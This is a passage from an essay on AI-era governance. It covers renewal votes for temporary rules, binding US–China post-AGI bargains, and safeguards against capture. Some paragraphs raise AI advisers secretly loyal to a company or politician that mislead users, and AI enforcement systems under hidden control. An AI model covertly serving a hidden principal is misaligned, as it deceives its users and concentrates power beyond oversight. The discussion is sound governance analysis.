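If the first renewal vote comes in year 20, the rule ends. If it comes in year 30, the beneficiaries have just enough votes to renew the rule, and they will win every later vote too. In general, when renewal takes *R* per cent of the votes, the first vote has to come before year

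2 × (*R* − 45).

That is year 12 if renewal takes 51%, and about year 43 if it takes two thirds. A higher renewal threshold therefore gives the drafters more time, but also makes it easier for a minority to end a good rule.

If the rule instead stands until 60% vote to repeal it, it never ends, because its opponents start with 55% and their share only falls. A falling threshold may not help them. Suppose the share needed for repeal drops from 60% to 50% over twenty years, or half a point a year. The opponents also lose half a point a year, so they stay 5 points short. After year 20, the threshold stops falling and the gap widens.

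More generally, suppose the threshold starts *s* points above the opponents' share and falls by *d* points a year, while the opponents lose *g* points a year. They catch up after

*s* / (*d* − *g*)

years, provided the threshold has not reached its floor by then. Here *d* and *g* are equal, so they never do. They also drop below half of the votes after year 10. With a floor of 50%, the threshold would have to fall by at least a full point a year to reach them in time, and even then they could repeal the rule only in year 10 itself, if exactly half the votes were enough.

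An expiry date also works better against steady gains than against accelerating ones. If the beneficiaries gained 5 points in the first decade and 10 in the second, they would have 60% by year 20 and win that vote. But some people who gain nothing from a rule may sincerely want to keep it. If gains were steady and a third of the others voted to keep the rule in year 20, it would get 70% of the votes, and its renewal would not be capture.

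Another reason to prefer a rule that lapses is that an expiry date that returns everyone to a fixed default should reduce the incentive to hold out. *Dynamic Collective Choice with Endogenous Status Quo* (Dziuda and Loeper, 2016) models negotiators whose preferences change and whose last agreement stays in force until they reach a new one. They disagree more often than they would with a fixed fallback, because a concession today also becomes the default tomorrow. If they are patient enough, even people who want nearly the same thing may never agree.

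### Bargains that a review would spoil

Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) raises the opposite worry, that delaying or reopening an agreement can destroy what made it worthwhile. A homeowner and an insurer can both gain from a contract only if they sign it before lightning strikes the house. Similarly, some bargains about the world after AGI are possible only while nobody knows who will come out ahead.

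The paper's main example is a bargain between the United States and China. Each has some chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to take nearly everything. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. The example assumes that each country values every tenfold increase in its resources equally, so going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000. At even odds, the gamble is worth the same to either country as a guaranteed 100 units, whereas an equal split would give each of them 5,000.

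In general, a country with probability *p* of winning should accept any guaranteed amount above 10^(4*p*) units. After both countries have received their minimum, the surplus left to share is

10,000 − 10^(4*p*) − 10^(4(1 − *p*)).

The surplus is 98% of all the resources at even odds. It falls to 60% when one side has a 90% chance of winning, 37% at 95% and 9% at 99%. The odds may move back towards even, but a move away from even reduces the surplus more than an equal move back would increase it. The surplus therefore shrinks over time on average, so both countries do best to agree early.

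Forethought sees two dangers in a deal with a fixed term. If one country is much stronger when the deal expires, the new deal will reflect its strength. And since both countries know this, they may race to be in the better position by then, and the original deal may collapse.

The paper's figures allow a rough estimate of how much countries could lose by reopening the deal. Suppose they must renegotiate once one of them has a 99% chance of winning, and neither knows in advance which it will be. The stronger country would insist on at least 9,120 units, and if they shared the surplus equally, the weaker one would get about 440. Before knowing its position, each country would value this arrangement at about 2,050 guaranteed units. That is less than half of what a binding equal split would give it, but twenty times what the gamble is worth without any deal. A temporary deal may therefore still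 be worth signing if a binding one isn't possible, provided it lasts through the race.

A review date can also make a deal possible. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because the governments that signed it did not know how valuable Antarctic resources would be.

The strongest reason against binding deals is that people may make them before they understand what they are giving up. In the 1990s, the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and knew little about shares, so they sold their vouchers for trivial sums, and a few insiders became extremely rich. Forethought suggests letting people stake no more than, say, 10% of their eventual claim on future resources. The parties could also let a future AI model void the deal if making it was a mistake given what they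 could have known at the time.

A voiding clause of this kind does less damage than a renewal vote, because a party could not use it to escape simply because it lost the bet. But whoever controls the AI model would control whether a party could get out. In a reply to Forethought's summary of the paper, Owen Cotton-Barratt asked whether the parties could fix only the general principles of an exchange and trust wiser people to work out fair terms later. That might avoid many early mistakes, but it would give those people much the same power as a body that votes on renewal.

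The arguments for early deals and for temporary laws conflict less than they seem to. Escape velocity is also a reason to divide power before anyone pulls ahead. Countries could therefore agree early and firmly on how much each will control, but put short terms on laws about how they may use it. Forethought mentions similarly limiting early deals to who owns future resources, not how the owners use them. MacAskill's draft AGI treaty does nearly the reverse by leaving the lasting division of power to talks after AGI arrives.

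### Safeguards against each kind of captor

Groups other than a rule's beneficiaries might also capture its renewal. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) warns that AI enforcement could give unprecedented legal power to whoever controls the AI agents, such as the companies that build them or an authoritarian government. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (2026) describes a risk from later governments. Officials make AI systems accountable by giving them standard procedures and stable criteria for review, but a successor with illiberal aims inherits those procedures and criteria and can learn which abuses will pass the checks.

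Drafters can give the renewal vote to people who do not benefit from the rule, perhaps a panel drawn by lot. In the worked example, such a panel would end the rule at its first vote, however late that came. But this safeguard does not work if the government chooses the panel, as Mali's did. Sometimes there may be no neutral voters. If a law lets people own AI systems, nearly every human might benefit from it, and the AI systems would vote as their makers had trained them to.

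An outside body can also restrain a company. *The Enlightened Absolutists* (2026), an essay by a political economist, objects that Anthropic writes, interprets and enforces Claude's constitution and can rewrite it at will. As a first step, the essay proposes a board of five to seven outsiders who could delay a model's release by 90 days while independent experts reviewed it. Employees could also trigger a delay by petition. More generally, the essay argues for an enforcer that the company cannot dismiss, under a contract the company cannot change alone. These measures would make it harder for managers to abandon their promises, but the company would have to agree to them first, and the board would do little to restrain a government that controlled the company's models.

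A short first term works best against people who gain power slowly. It does nothing about a group that can win the vote on the first day. Frequent renewals also create more opportunities for lobbying and blackmail. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) recommends automatic expiry for AI systems that a government introduces in an emergency, and independent boards that can withdraw permission earlier. The boards are useful because a government with emergency powers can entrench itself before even a short term ends.

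If rules expire in different years, a party that wins one election or exploits one crisis cannot renew them all at once. Staggering the dates protects well against a temporary majority but poorly against a group that keeps growing, because the last rules come up for renewal when that group is strongest. Rules about elections, courts and the control of military AI should therefore come up first, while people can still remove whoever has abused them.

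Drafters can also limit the number of renewals. One model clause in PILPG's *Peace Agreement Draft Language Guide* allows a transitional period to be extended only once, for no longer than it originally lasted. A government bound by this clause could not extend an eighteen-month transition to ten years. But Goïta's government replaced its own charter, and a ruler who can do that can remove any limit in it. A strict limit would also end MacAskill's period of reflection even if people had not finished thinking, which is a reason to limit the length of each term instead.

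Independent AI advice helps when people would renew a bad rule because they misunderstand it. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill wants citizens to have wide access to highly capable AI advisers that can tell them how to keep power democratically distributed. He also wants these advisers to push back on a user's selfish or foolish aims, much as a president is better served by people of good character than by flatterers.

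But an AI adviser might be secretly loyal to the company or politician behind it. Using several providers makes this less dangerous, though there may not be many to choose from. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* cites a finding that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88% of businesses' use of language models through programming interfaces in 2025, so a fault at one of them could mislead many people at once. Good advice also doesn't help voters if the government ignores their votes, and rulers will have their own AI advisers to tell them how to stay in power.

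Finally, drafters can exempt a small core of rights from both expiry and amendment, including free speech, the right to organise and the right to vote. Without these rights, opponents of a rule could never win a renewal vote. Even a 60% majority that had followed every procedure could not remove or weaken them. The core might also need to leave some room for disobedience. *Superintelligence and Law* warns that perfect enforcement could end civil disobedience and obstruct attempts to reform the law.

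A protected core is a form of lock-in, so any mistake in it would be permanent. The safest core therefore includes only what people need in order to change everything else. It has to define who counts as a voter, because a government or company that could create unlimited digital citizens could reach any voting threshold. Even a well-written core doesn't protect against somebody who secretly controls the AI systems that enforce it. Independent experts would have to inspect those systems before they replace soldiers and police, who could have refused orders.
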